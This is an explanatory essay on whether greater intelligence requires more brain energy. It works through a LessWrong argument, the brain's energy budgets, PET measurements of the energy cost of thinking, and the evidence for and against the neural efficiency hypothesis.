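# Whether Much Higher Intelligence Must Cost More Energy: Brain Hardware, Software and Training

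## What is claimed, and the ideas needed to judge it

The human brain makes up about 2% of an adult's weight but accounts for about 20% of the energy the body uses at rest, according to *The metabolic costs of cognition* (Jamadar, Behler and colleagues, 2025). That is roughly 17 watts. Some writers conclude that intelligence itself requires this energy, so a mind far more able than the ordinary human one would have to use more. Others think that better organisation, learning and upbringing could produce such a mind on the same 17 watts.

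### The claim that every gain costs energy

The boldest version of the energy view comes from CasioTheSane, a user of LessWrong, a discussion site where members often write about reasoning and AI. In the post *Thermodynamics of Intelligence and Cognitive Enhancement*, CasioTheSane writes, "Any increase in intelligence implies a corresponding increase in brain energy consumption."

CasioTheSane proposes that energy explains Algernon's law, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's name for the claim that any simple major enhancement of human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage. In the textbook account, a neuron uses energy even at rest, because ions leak across its membrane and molecular pumps push them back to keep the cell ready to fire. The pumps run on ATP, the molecule that carries usable energy around the cell. This is a problem for the proposal, because if resting neurons use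 a lot of the brain's energy, a brain could in principle use less at rest, put the difference into thinking, and get smarter without using more energy overall.

Gilbert Ling's "association-induction hypothesis" would rule out that possibility. Ling proposed that ATP unfolds proteins inside the cell, the exposed charges pull the surrounding water into an ordered gel, and the gel keeps some ions out and holds others in. On this account, the neuron needs energy only to rebuild the gel after firing, not to maintain it. CasioTheSane infers that nearly all of the brain's energy already does useful work, which would leave no waste to recover, and adds that brain energy use seems to correlate with intelligence across mammals.

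The claim is only that greater intelligence requires extra energy, not that extra energy is enough to produce it. CasioTheSane is unsure whether raising brain metabolism would make anyone cleverer, but thinks it unlikely that anyone could become cleverer without it. The practical advice that follows is to dismiss any "smart drug" that doesn't raise the brain's oxidative metabolism.

### Why Ling's theory fails, and why that doesn't settle the matter

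Biologists reject Ling's account, and a commenter who worked on energy metabolism explained why under the post. Ling's main argument against ion pumps was a calculation that they would need 15 to 30 times as much energy as cells had available. The commenter found that Ling had underestimated the energy available from metabolism by a factor of about 12, by leaving out the entropy term in the breakdown of ATP and about three quarters of the heat term. Correcting these errors reduces the shortfall to a factor of between 1.25 and 2.5, and Ling gave no error bars. The commenter also cited a study in which liver cells used about 75% of their energy to maintain ion gradients when starved of oxygen, a condition rather like those in Ling's experiments, but less than a quarter in normal conditions.

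Ling also described an experiment in which frog muscle cells, cut in half with their cut ends in a salt solution, went on exchanging ions normally, which seems strange if an intact membrane controls the ions. But the solution contained plenty of calcium, which makes the tiny membrane bubbles inside a cell fuse. When experimenters tore away about an eighth of a starfish egg's membrane, a new one formed within seconds. Cytoplasm dripped into a calcium solution sealed itself off, but in calcium-free liquid it leaked its dye. Ling's muscle cells may well have resealed too, perhaps a little way back from the cut, where Ling's microscope images would not have shown it. In response to the criticism, CasioTheSane promised to recheck Ling's work and admitted to having read it too kindly. Years later another commenter defended Ling and pointed to newer experiments on water in cells, but offered no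 corrected version of the energy calculation.

The post's physiology is therefore wrong, but its claim survives because it relates two things that researchers can measure separately, how well people do on mental tests and how much fuel their brains use. Raichle (2015), in *The restless brain*, credits Louis Sokoloff, Seymour Kety and their colleagues with observing, more than fifty years earlier, that performing a task barely changes the brain's total consumption. A common modern method is FDG-PET, in which a researcher injects a radioactive relative of glucose. Brain cells take it up as they would glucose, but it gets stuck partway through being broken down. A scanner then shows how quickly each region is taking up fuel. Researchers can compare those readings with test scores without taking a view on what holds potassium inside a cell.

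The inference would fail even if Ling were right. Suppose idle neurons use no energy and every joule goes into firing, growth or adaptation. It wouldn't follow that the brain does these things in the best possible way, just as a computer with no idle losses can still run a slow program. Even if a theory of ions showed that the brain wastes little energy, it wouldn't show that the brain wastes little computation. The post also hardly needed Ling to argue that idling takes a modest share of the energy in grey matter, which does most of the processing. In the conventional energy budget that Jamadar and colleagues give, maintaining resting potentials takes about 20% of the energy of grey matter, though 58% in white matter, the long-distance cabling.

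CasioTheSane also conceded in the comments that the post never defined intelligence, and that the whole post depends on a strong link between energy use and mental activity, which might be unfounded.

### Where the figure of 17 watts comes from

Published figures for the brain's power range from about 10 to about 20 watts, mostly because people count different things. The review *Synapses* gives the underlying measurements. An average adult brain weighs 1.4 of the body's 70 kilograms and uses about 49 of the 250 millilitres of oxygen that the resting body consumes each minute. That gives the 2% and the 20%. Burning one mole of glucose takes six moles of oxygen and releases 2,801 kilojoules, or about 20.8 joules per millilitre of oxygen, so

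$$49\ \text{mL/min} \times 20.8\ \text{J/mL} \approx 1{,}020\ \text{J/min} \approx 17\ \text{W}.$$

Seventeen watts amounts to about 350 kilocalories a day. The same conversion puts the whole resting body at about 87 watts.

The lower figures count only the energy that reaches ATP. *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* (2020) puts this at 1,235 of the 2,801 kilojoules, or 44%, with the rest lost before neurons can use it. It estimates that the human brain uses 9.6 watts on this measure, which is equivalent to about 22 watts of glucose energy. The two estimates therefore still disagree, but by less than it first appears. Glucose energy is the right measure of how much food a brain needs.

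### The von Neumann argument

The best-known example for the opposing view comes from the discussion of Jacob Cannell's LessWrong essay *Brain Efficiency* (2022). Cannell argues that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the physical limits on energy efficiency for a computer of its size. Another post, *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, disputes that estimate. One commenter replied to Cannell with the example of John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician who did founding work in game theory and computer design. Von Neumann had a human brain on a human energy budget, yet the commenter described him as "orders of magnitude more productive" than other people (an order of magnitude is a factor of ten). Another participant turned this into an argument about software, inferring that people like von Neumann and the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan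 must have been running a better algorithm, since they had the same evolved tissue as everybody else.

Cannell replied that he had mentioned von Neumann only as an example of a human calculator, to show that brains can learn fairly efficient circuits for arithmetic even though evolution never selected for arithmetic. He denied that von Neumann is evidence that a human brain can be orders of magnitude more productive, but didn't say why. The essay also excludes the efficiency of the learned, many-step methods that people use to discover a theory or design an algorithm, so the von Neumann argument could hold even if Cannell is right about the brain's hardware.

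The half of the argument about power is solid, even though it doesn't rest on a measurement of von Neumann's metabolism. A brain that used ten times the normal power would draw 170 watts, about twice what an entire resting body uses, so a tenfold difference in energy use can't be what separates the most accomplished people from the average.

The half about productivity is much weaker. Output is a poor measure of what a brain is doing because advantages multiply. If an important result depends on five separate abilities, someone who is 1.6 times as good as a colleague at each will be about ten times as productive (1.6⁵ ≈ 10.5), even before counting good collaborators, long hours or a famous name. Cannell is right not to infer from extraordinary achievements that a brain computes ten or a hundred times more efficiently. But he goes too far in treating von Neumann's case as no evidence at all,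 since it suggests that a large difference in ability can come with only a small difference in power use.

A brain that is more intelligent than another but uses the same power doesn't necessarily run a better algorithm. Two brains could each draw 17 watts and still differ in their number of neurons, how directly their regions connect, or how fast signals travel between them, and some of these are hardware differences.

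### Intelligence, hardware and cost

The two sides disagree partly because they measure intelligence differently. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and general intelligence, or *g*, is the statistical factor those scores share. IQ is its usual measure, scaled so that the mean is 100 and the standard deviation is 15. About one person in 44 scores above 130 and about one in 30,000 above 160. IQ measures where a person stands among other people, not how much thinking a brain gets done, so a score of 150 does not mean one and a half times the intelligence of a score of 100. This makes the word "corresponding" in CasioTheSane's sentence ambiguous. It could mean that higher scores always come with at least slightly higher energy consumption, which only careful measurement could rule out. It could also mean that power rises in proportion to ability, which would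 require a unit of ability. Talk of von Neumann's "orders of magnitude" requires such a unit too.

Hardware here means the amount of tissue or circuitry and the number of elementary operations it can perform per second. Software means the wiring pattern, learning rules, learned connections and strategies that determine how those operations are used. The two are easy to separate on a computer, where the same chip can run a good program or a bad one. They are harder to separate in a brain because the synapses that store what a person has learned also do the computing, so learning a language physically changes the hardware. The distinction is still useful because it separates having more operations available from getting more out of each one.

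Making a mind also takes energy at several stages. The 17 watts is only the energy needed to run a mind that already exists. Growing and training one takes energy too, and in humans it takes a lot. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* puts the brain's share of resting metabolism at roughly 87% in a newborn and 44% at age five, against 20–25% in adults. Other figures for newborns are lower, and Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* gives 65%. Even at the adult rate, a brain uses about 3,000 kilowatt-hours in twenty years. Finally, it takes energy or computation to discover the design, through hundreds of millions of years of evolution for brains and through researchers' failed experiments for AI systems.

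An improvement can raise one of these energy requirements without changing another. Ten extra years of excellent teaching would add to the energy needed to build a mind but might not change the energy needed to run it. Teaching is part of the development environment, meaning everything outside the genes that shapes a mind as it grows, including nutrition, practice and culture. The counterpart for an AI system is its training data and tasks.

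### Three questions that get mixed up

Whether thinking harder uses more energy is a question about one brain at different moments, such as when a person does mental arithmetic and when they daydream.

Another question is whether more intelligent people have brains that use more energy. This compares different people, so the answer does not depend on the previous one. Every brain might draw nearly constant power all day, while the brains of high scorers, perhaps because they are larger, draw more than others. The LessWrong discussion confused the two questions. A commenter recalled being taught in a physiology lecture that the brain uses the same energy at work and at rest, and CasioTheSane treated this as a threat to the whole article. It challenges the idea that mental effort uses extra energy, but it is not evidence either way about whether more intelligent people's brains use more.

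Comparisons between people can't fully show whether a mind beyond the human range would need more power, because human brains are all minor variations on one design, and a relation that is invisible within a narrow range may matter a great deal outside it. The energy view has respectable support here from sources independent of Ling. Scientific American reports that as brains get bigger, neurons sit farther apart and signals take longer to cross. Thicker nerve fibres carry signals faster, but doubling a fibre's width doubles its energy use and adds only about 40% to its speed. Making the parts smaller increases noise. Simon Laughlin, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, calculated with collaborators that in fibres 150 to 200 nanometres across, a single ion channel opening by chance can set off a false signal. These limits apply to improving a brain by adding neurons or making them smaller. They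 don't settle how much a different arrangement of the same neurons could do.

The amount of power an AI system uses doesn't by itself show how much its abilities require. Electricity is cheap, so engineers will give a system a thousand times the power of a brain if that is the quickest way to make it work. A commenter on Cannell's essay illustrated this by comparing birds with aeroplanes. Birds fly very efficiently per calorie, but an airliner burns far more fuel and gets from New York to London sooner, and fuel is cheap enough that people accept this.

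## What the brain spends energy on, and what hard thinking adds

Most of the brain's 17 watts goes on pumping ions. A neuron keeps sodium mostly outside its membrane and potassium mostly inside, which gives it a voltage, like a charged battery. To signal, it opens channels that let some of the ions through, which takes almost no energy. Pumps then have to push the ions back, and according to *The Energy Homeostasis Principle*, this takes most of the energy a neuron uses for signalling.

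### From one neuron to the next

In Jamadar and colleagues' energy budget for grey matter, signalling uses 70% of the total. Neurons send signals as action potentials, or spikes, which are brief pulses of voltage that travel down the neuron's output fibre (the axon). Undoing the ion movements of spikes takes 9% of the total. When a spike reaches a synapse, it lets in calcium, which triggers the release of a chemical transmitter, usually glutamate. The calcium step takes 8%. The transmitter then opens channels in the next neuron, and ions pour in. Synaptic transmission is the largest item, at 49%, mostly because these ions have to be pumped out again. Recycling the used transmitter takes the remaining 4%.

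The rest goes to maintaining resting potentials (20%) and to housekeeping (11%), the chemistry that keeps a cell alive and in shape whether or not it is signalling. (Rounding pushes the total slightly over 100%.) Engl, Jolivet and colleagues (2016), in *Non-signalling energy use in the developing rat brain*, blocked one housekeeping process after another in slices of young rat brain and measured how far oxygen use fell. Rebuilding the cell's internal scaffolding used the most energy, with actin filaments accounting for 25% of the slices' oxygen use and microtubules for 22%. Fat synthesis accounted for 18%, and making proteins used little. These shares can't be compared directly with the 11%, because a slice cut off from the rest of the brain receives few signals, so non-signalling work takes up a larger share of its energy.

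White matter uses its energy very differently. Signalling takes only 18%, and resting potentials and housekeeping take the other 82%. That makes sense because white matter is mainly axons, with a lot of membrane to keep charged and few synapses.

### The two grey-matter budgets

Jamadar and colleagues also quote a budget for rodents in which spikes take 47% of the energy instead of 9%. It comes from *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain* (2001), by David Attwell and Simon Laughlin. With a detail about calcium from *Synapses*, the two compare like this:

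| Share of grey-matter energy | Newer budget | Rodent budget of 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Action potentials | 9% | 47% |
| Synaptic transmission (currents in the receiving neuron) | 49% | 34% |
| Presynaptic calcium | 8% | 3% |
| Transmitter recycling | 4% | 3% |
| Resting potentials | 20% | 13% |
| Housekeeping | 11% | left out |

Most of the gap has causes other than the difference between rats and people. Attwell and Laughlin divided up only the energy for excitatory signalling, so their total excludes housekeeping. Excluding it makes little difference, since it raises the spikes' share of the newer budget only from 9% to 10%.

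The bigger problem was that Attwell and Laughlin assumed rodent neurons were as inefficient as the squid's giant axon, where Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley had worked out the physics of the spike. In the squid axon, sodium is still flowing in when potassium starts flowing out. The two currents partly cancel, so the cell moves far more ions than the spike needs and then has to pump them all back. In 2009, a team including Arnd Roth of University College London measured spikes in axons from the rat hippocampus and found that the two currents hardly overlap. Scientific American's *Earlier Model of Human Brain's Energy Usage Underestimated Its Efficiency* reports that this made the spikes about three times as efficient as the squid model implied.

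Cutting the 47% for spikes to a third of its value and recalculating the total lowers their share of the rodent energy budget to about 23%. A later budget quoted in *The Energy Homeostasis Principle*, which also assumes four spikes a second, gives 22%. The early calculations probably also underestimated the energy synapses use, because, according to *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design of the cerebral cortex*, they assumed too small a chance that a spike would release transmitter. Roth's team put the split between spikes and synapses at about 15 to 85, which matches the ratio of 9% to 49% in the newer budget. Assuming fewer spikes per second also raises the share that goes to resting potentials.

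None of this changes the 17 watts, only where they go. But the squid episode bears on the larger dispute because the same kind of signal can take very different amounts of energy, depending on design. Sengupta, Stemmler and colleagues (2010), in *Action Potential Energy Efficiency Varies Among Neuron Types in Vertebrates and Invertebrates*, found in their models that changing the overlap between the two currents can raise the energy of a spike more than tenfold. They also found that several mammalian neurons already run close to the minimum, which suggests that evolution has made most of this particular saving.

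### Sending a result costs more than working it out

Neurons add up their inputs and send the result to other neurons. Levy and Calvert (2021), in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, estimate how much energy each step uses. They count the adding up as computation, and the spikes along the axon and transmitter release at the far end as communication. Communication uses so much more energy partly because the inputs are added up in one cell, while the result has to travel along a branching fibre to a great many synapses, and pumps have to recharge the membrane along the whole route.

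It is less clear how far to trust the number 35, because it depends heavily on what counts as computation and what counts as communication. In the newer budget above, currents in the receiving neurons are the largest single item. If all of those currents counted as computation, computation would use more energy than communication. It is safer to conclude that sending signals over long routes and to many recipients takes a lot of energy. Brain anatomy is consistent with this. Jamadar and colleagues note that most of the brain's connections are local, and that the few long ones run mainly between heavily connected hubs.

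Computer engineers face a similar imbalance. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* gives figures of about 20 femtojoules for adding two 32-bit numbers on a chip and about 1.3 nanojoules for fetching them from memory, some 64,000 times as much. If most of the energy goes to moving information, a layout that needs fewer or shorter messages would save energy without losing any computation, and the savings could be used for more thinking. This is probably the best physiological reason to take the "better organisation" view seriously.

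A brain with a bigger energy supply could send more information through the same neurons by firing them faster, but each bit would take more energy. Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think?* (2025) reports that, according to the neuroscientist Zahid Padamsey, a neuron could in theory fire up to 500 times a second and would transmit the most information at about 250. Real neurons average about 4. Padamsey attributes this low rate to evolution maximising information per molecule of ATP, which peaks below 10 firings a second.

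### How PET measures fuel use

Counting ATP directly in a living person's brain would be highly invasive, so researchers track glucose. FDG-PET compares how fast each bit of tissue traps the tracer with how much tracer is in the blood. That ratio, called *K*ᵢ, gives the glucose use:

$$\text{glucose use} = \frac{K_i \times \text{glucose concentration in the blood}}{0.65}$$

The 0.65 corrects for differences in how the brain handles the tracer and glucose. Because the tracer gets stuck early in metabolism, the method can't measure how much ATP the cell eventually got.

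In the traditional version, the researcher injects the tracer all at once and gets a single average for the whole scan. Comparing work with rest then takes two scans, often on different days, and anything that changed in between adds noise. Functional PET avoids this by infusing the tracer continuously, so the researcher can watch uptake speed up and slow down as the person starts and stops a task, in blocks as short as a few minutes. Blazey, Lee and colleagues (2026) explain the drawback in *Task-evoked deactivations*: researchers have to model what the signal would have been without the task, and there is no agreed way to do it.

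Functional MRI is more common than either, but it measures blood oxygenation, not fuel use. Blazey and colleagues measured both at once in 22 older adults, at rest and during two tasks. When people started working, the MRI signal showed its usual drop in some regions that are busiest at rest, but glucose use there did not fall, and in the posterior cingulate cortex it rose. So when researchers use functional MRI to compare more and less intelligent people, a region that looks quieter isn't necessarily using less energy.

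### What a hard task adds

Jamadar and colleagues conclude that goal-directed tasks add about 5% to the brain's resting energy use. In *The restless brain*, Raichle puts it at "often less than 5%". In watts:

$$0.05 \times 17\ \text{W} = 0.85\ \text{W}, \qquad 0.85\ \text{W} \times 86{,}400\ \text{s} \approx 73\ \text{kJ} \approx 18\ \text{kcal}.$$

At an added 0.85 watts, someone who concentrated without a break would burn about 18 extra kilocalories in 24 hours, or about 6 in an eight-hour working day. The 0.85 watts is about 1% of the power the body uses at rest.

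The number is this small partly because a task puts extra load on only some of the brain. *Reconfiguration of functional brain networks and metabolic cost converge during task performance* used functional PET on people playing easy and hard versions of Tetris. Glucose use rose in the regions the game engaged, and in most of them it rose further in the hard version. But the three regions analysed in detail total about 70 cubic centimetres, roughly 5% of the brain. *Brains Are Expensive, but Cognition Is Often Cheap*, a review by Kondrakiewicz and Nawrocka (2025), notes that oxygen and glucose use in a region rarely changes by more than 25%. A 25% rise in 5% of the brain would add only a little over 1% to the total. The true figure is higher because other regions also become more active and grey matter uses more energy than average brain tissue. Some regions may use less energy during a task,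 which would partly offset this.

Few studies have reported how much a task changes the whole brain's energy use. Kondrakiewicz and Nawrocka cite three, whose results range from no significant effect to an increase of about 10%. Blazey and colleagues found average increases within that range for their two tasks, 2.6% and 8.0%, but neither increase was statistically robust.

One result is well outside that range, though. In *Methylphenidate Decreased the Amount of Glucose Needed by the Brain to Perform a Cognitive Task* (Volkow, Fowler and colleagues, 2008), 23 healthy adults did arithmetic for money, with the difficulty adjusted so that everyone got about 80% right. Compared with looking at pictures of nature, the arithmetic raised whole-brain glucose use by 21% on average. People varied widely (the standard deviation was 26 points), but with 23 of them the standard error is only about 5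 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the increase. Perhaps working near the limit of one's ability for money is more demanding than the tasks in other studies, or perhaps it is just more exciting. Either way, 5% looks like a typical value rather than a maximum. Even a 21% increase would be only 3.6 watts, or about 74 kilocalories if sustained for a full day.

The same experiment is a problem for CasioTheSane's rule about smart drugs. When the participants took 20 milligrams of methylphenidate (the stimulant sold as Ritalin) before the arithmetic, their brains' glucose use rose by 11% instead of 21%, and they earned about the same money. The drug made no difference to glucose use when they only looked at pictures. Someone following the rule would reject methylphenidate because it didn't raise brain metabolism, even though it apparently let the brain do the same work with less glucose.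 The drug didn't make the group better at arithmetic. Seven people earned more with it, four earned less and twelve earned the same, but the researchers kept adjusting the difficulty, which left little room for any improvement to show. The result is evidence that a brain can do a given task with less energy, but it doesn't show that a drug can make anyone cleverer without using more.

### Measurements of the whole body

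Researchers can also measure the energy used by the whole body during thinking, which accounts for any compensation elsewhere in the brain or body. Kondrakiewicz and Nawrocka report that activities such as reading, writing and studying use between 0 and 50% more energy than the basal rate, which is what a person uses lying in bed doing nothing. Nearly all of this increase seems to come from posture, since people who read in a chair use the same energy as people who just sit in one, or very slightly more. Walking slowly adds about 100%.

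This makes it very hard to believe the popular claim that chess players burn 6,000 kilocalories a day during tournaments, at least twice what an average person uses. If the extra 3,000 kilocalories went on thinking, the player's brain would have to draw nearly ten times its normal power. Kondrakiewicz and Nawrocka couldn't trace the number's origin, but suspect that someone extrapolated it from players' high heart rates. When researchers measured chess players in a laboratory, the players didn't use significantly more energy during a game than while sitting and resting. Some players do seem to lose weight at tournaments, but stress explains this better than hard thinking does.

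Thinking hard still feels like work, and some psychologists once believed that it used up the brain's glucose. Other researchers failed to reproduce the key finding, that consuming glucose restores a tired mind. One alternative explanation is that fatigue signals there might be a better use of one's time. Another is that glutamate builds up in the prefrontal cortex after long effort, and the brain has trouble keeping it below toxic levels.

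### Why rest saves so little

Hard thinking adds little partly because the brain already uses so much energy at rest. A muscle can nearly switch off, and intense exercise can raise its oxygen use as much as 70-fold. Neurons have a much narrower range. They keep firing even without a particular stimulus, and Kondrakiewicz and Nawrocka cite recent work suggesting that they must, because a neuron that stopped would accumulate toxic forms of oxygen. People told to rest also keep thinking, remembering things or planning dinner, so a comparison between task and rest is between two kinds of mental activity.

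Jamadar and colleagues describe a possible benefit of constant background activity. Theoretical work suggests that it keeps circuits close to the point of responding, so a small amount of extra energy produces a large, fast increase in local computation. A much quieter brain would use less energy but be slower to respond.

Kondrakiewicz and Nawrocka report that in hungry mice, the number of spikes in the visual cortex stayed the same, but the neurons saved energy by controlling their resting voltage less tightly, which made their coding of what the mice saw less precise. This is decent evidence for a modest version of the energy view, that less power can mean worse processing within one brain. It doesn't show that a well-fed brain would benefit from more power.

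### Costs that don't show up in the 5%

Signalling may take the most energy in the brain's most sophisticated regions. Castrillon, Epp and colleagues (2023), in *An energy costly architecture of neuromodulators for human brain evolution and cognition*, scanned 30 healthy people at rest with simultaneous PET and MRI. For each small patch of cortex, they measured glucose use and connectivity, meaning how closely its activity rose and fell with activity elsewhere. Glucose use increased roughly linearly with connectivity. The patches that used more glucose than their connectivity predicted were mostly in frontal and parietal networks that serve attention and control. Signalling there used up to 67% more energy than in sensory and motor networks.

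The researchers traced the extra energy use to neuromodulators such as serotonin and dopamine. These adjust how excitable whole circuits are, through a chain of chemical steps that takes more energy than an ordinary fast signal. The brain regions that are most enlarged in humans compared with chimpanzees also tended to use more energy, which fits the view that human intelligence requires extra energy.

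There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on the 67% figure. It appears to compare the two extremes, since leftover glucose use ranged up to about 25% either side of the average, and 1.25 is 67% more than 0.75. The link with evolutionary expansion was weak (a correlation of 0.30) and only just statistically significant. In *Network-specific metabolic cost of functional connectivity in the human brain*, Tüchler, Falb and colleagues (2026) measured how much glucose use changes when connectivity changes, and got a different ranking in three datasets. On that measure, the default mode network, which is most active at rest, ranked highest and fronto-temporal networks ranked lowest.

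Castrillon and colleagues also found that the human brain as a whole uses about as much glucose as expected for its size. Across ten mammals, glucose use per unit of volume falls as brains get bigger, in proportion to volume to the power −0.14. Total use therefore grows as volume to the power 0.86, so a brain twice the size needs about 1.8 times the energy. Doubling the size of a human brain would raise its energy use from 17 watts to about 31.

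Learning also uses extra energy. According to Kondrakiewicz and Nawrocka, studies that follow people over time usually find that energy use is highest while they are learning a completely new skill, and that it can return to baseline after training. In insects, forming long-term memories can reduce the chance of survival when food is scarce. An average across people doing familiar tasks would miss most of this extra energy use.

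The largest of these hidden energy demands comes in childhood. *Metabolic costs and evolutionary implications of human brain development* (Kuzawa, Chugani and colleagues, 2014) used existing PET and MRI data to calculate the brain's glucose use from birth to adulthood. At its peak, this was equivalent to 66% of the body's resting metabolism, or 43% of the child's total daily energy needs, which also include moving, digesting and growing. According to PsyPost, the brain's share of resting metabolism reaches 66% at age four, and its total glucose use peaks at five. Researchers had thought the burden was heaviest at birth, as the earlier figures for newborns imply.

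Children appear to grow slowly because their brains use so much energy. From infancy to puberty, the body grew more slowly when the brain used more glucose. A five-year-old's brain is rapidly building and pruning synapses, and comparing an adult doing sums with an adult daydreaming would not capture the energy this takes.

Synapses also need a continuous supply of energy. *Approximate invariance of metabolic energy per synapse during development in mammalian brains* (2012) divided the cortex's glucose use by its number of synapses at different ages, and found that the result hardly changed. In primates it was about 7,000 molecules of glucose per synapse per second, give or take 2,000. At the 2,801 kilojoules per mole used earlier, that is about 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ watts per synapse. The 0.85 watts that a hard task adds would therefore support roughly 26 trillion more synapses if it were supplied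 day and night.

The 5% increase during hard thinking doesn't show that a more capable brain would need little energy. It comes from subtracting a brain's energy use at rest from the same brain's use at work, which cancels out the energy needed to keep the tissue alive and ready. For example, hard thinking might raise one brain's power use from 17 watts to 17.85, and a larger brain's from 25 to 25.85. Both would use an extra 0.85 watts, but the larger brain would still need almost 50% more energy in total.

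## Whether more intelligent people have costlier brains

A brain's total power use is its power use per gram multiplied by its weight, and most scanning studies of intelligence have looked at only one of the two. People who score high on intelligence tests have often shown less brain activity than others in studies that measure activity, and have had slightly larger brains in studies that measure volume. Whether intelligence takes extra energy depends on how reliable these findings are and whether the lower activity offsets the larger size.

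### The neural efficiency hypothesis

The idea that more intelligent brains work less hard goes back to a PET experiment that Richard Haier and colleagues published in 1988. Eight people solved Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, a test of picking the missing piece of an abstract pattern, while their brains took up the tracer. According to Larson, Haier and colleagues (1995), in *Evaluation of a “Mental Effort” Hypothesis*, the people who solved more puzzles used less glucose all over the cortex, not just in the regions that other evidence links to reasoning.

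Haier developed this into the neural efficiency hypothesis, the claim that more intelligent people show less brain activation than others on the same task. One proposed mechanism was pruning, the removal of surplus synapses grown in childhood. Haier suggested that a brain that prunes too little keeps redundant circuits, which use energy without helping.

The correlations were very large. *Brain Size and Cerebral Glucose Metabolic Rate* (Haier, Chueh and colleagues, 1995) reports statistically significant correlations from −0.72 to −0.84, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relation. *Neural efficiency as a function of task demands* (Dunst, Benedek and colleagues, 2014) gives a range of −0.48 to −0.84 for the same experiment. The weaker values probably weren't significant, because with eight people a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.71 to pass the usual test. That threshold also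 helps explain why the published correlations were so large, since any correlation that passes it will look large even if the true correlation is weaker. The 95% confidence interval around −0.72 runs from −0.95 to −0.03.

Later researchers got mixed results. The review *Intelligence and neural efficiency* (2009) covers 54 studies. Dunst and colleagues report that 29 of them supported the hypothesis, 9 found the opposite, and 16 supported it only when researchers took account of factors such as sex, type of task or brain region. Those 16 are weak support, because each way of dividing the data gives another chance to find a negative correlation. For example, *Investigating Neural Efficiency in the Visuo-Spatial Domain* (Lipp, Benedek and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment using EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. More intelligent women showed less brain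 activity only on a verbal task, and more intelligent men only on a spatial one. A second experiment found a similar pattern, so the pattern may well be real, but the original hypothesis didn't predict it.

### Making the task equally hard for everyone

The low scorers in the 1988 study may have used more glucose simply because everyone worked on the same puzzles and they had to try harder. Larson and colleagues point out that pupils widen with mental effort, and that in an earlier experiment they widened more in low scorers than in high scorers. Lower glucose use, like smaller pupils, may be a result of finding the puzzles easier rather than a cause of intelligence.

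Larson and colleagues tested this explanation on 28 men, half with an average IQ of about 123 and half about 104. In two 32-minute sessions, each man saw lists of digits on a screen and repeated them backwards. A computer adjusted the length of the lists to keep him at 90% correct in the easy session and 75% in the hard one. The glucose figures below are averages over both halves of the cortex, in micromoles per 100 grams of tissue per minute.

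| Group | Digits, easy | Digits, hard | Glucose, easy | Glucose, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average IQ about 104 | 4.5 | 6.1 | 32.6 | 30.4 |
| Average IQ about 123 | 5.2 | 7.0 | 33.6 | 35.6 |

When difficulty was matched, the negative relation disappeared. In the hard session, the more able men used about 17% more glucose per gram than the average men. This overall difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.07), but there was clearer evidence that the groups responded differently to the harder lists (*p* = 0.013), with glucose use rising in the more able men and falling in the average men.

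It's hard to say why the average men's glucose use fell. They may have put in less effort, and the computer would have hidden this by giving them shorter lists. But their lists were still much longer than in the easy session, so they can't have given up altogether. The abler men were also reversing seven digits instead of six, so their extra glucose use may simply reflect the extra work.

Dunst and colleagues ran a more careful version with functional MRI. From 298 people who had taken an intelligence test, they picked two groups and got usable scans from 58 people. The 28 in the lower group had an average IQ of 93, and the 30 in the higher group averaged 123. In the scanner, everyone had to find the next number in a series. An easy series was 25, 28, 27, 30, 29, 32 (the answer is 31), and a hard one was 32, 34, 16, 38, 8, 42 (the answer is 4, because every second number, starting with the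 first, halves).

The lower group got easy and medium items, and the higher group got medium and hard ones. The researchers chose the items so that each group would solve about 80% of its easier set and 50% of its harder set. The lower group actually solved 62% and 48%, and the higher group 68% and 45%, so the groups were well matched even though the items were harder than planned. Because both groups did the medium items, the experiment also allowed the traditional comparison, in which everyone does identical problems.

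When the problems were equally hard for each person, Dunst and colleagues found no difference in brain activation between the groups, on either the easier or the harder sets. When both groups did the same items of medium difficulty, the more intelligent group solved more of them (68% against 48%) and was faster (26 seconds against 31). It also had lower activation in one region, the right insula, which helps the brain switch between networks. Dunst and colleagues conclude that neural efficiency mostly reflects how demanding a task is for the person doing it.

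That conclusion is plausible, but the experiment supports it less firmly than it might seem. With about 30 people in each group, it had a good chance of detecting only fairly large differences, of around three quarters of a standard deviation or more, even before any correction for searching the whole brain. The effect that matching was supposed to remove was also weak without matching. It appeared in only one region, and Dunst and colleagues acknowledge that it would not have survived a stricter statistical threshold.

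Lipp and colleagues found even less of a relationship on a spatial task. They scanned 40 teenagers while they rotated arrows in their heads. In the eight regions where the task raised activity, the size of the increase did not correlate significantly with intelligence.

Several other experiments fit the idea that more able people's brains work harder when a problem is hard. Dunst and colleagues cite one in which high scorers had lower activation on easy items and tended to have higher activation on hard ones, and others in which high scorers' activation rose more steeply with difficulty. The usual explanation is that people who expect to fail stop trying, while people who think they can solve the problem keep going. If so, the most intelligent people might use the least extra energy on an easy problem and the most on a very hard one.

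### Why a quieter brain may use just as much energy

Even if the neural efficiency hypothesis were entirely right, it wouldn't show that more intelligent people's brains use less energy overall. "Activation" is usually a difference in activity between two conditions. In the insula, for instance, both of Dunst and colleagues' groups were less active during the number series than during the control task, which was to watch a row of zeros and press a button when they changed. The more intelligent group's activity fell further. We can infer very little from this about how much energy either group's brains used in total.

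The possible savings are also small. If a very able person needed only half of the 0.85 watts that a hard task typically adds, they would save about 0.4 watts, and only while doing the task.

Another problem with functional MRI is that it doesn't measure fuel use. Lipp and colleagues found one significant correlation with intelligence, in a region around the posterior cingulate cortex where the MRI signal drops during the task. The signal dropped more in people with lower intelligence scores. But in the simultaneous scans described earlier, glucose use in this region rose while the MRI signal fell.

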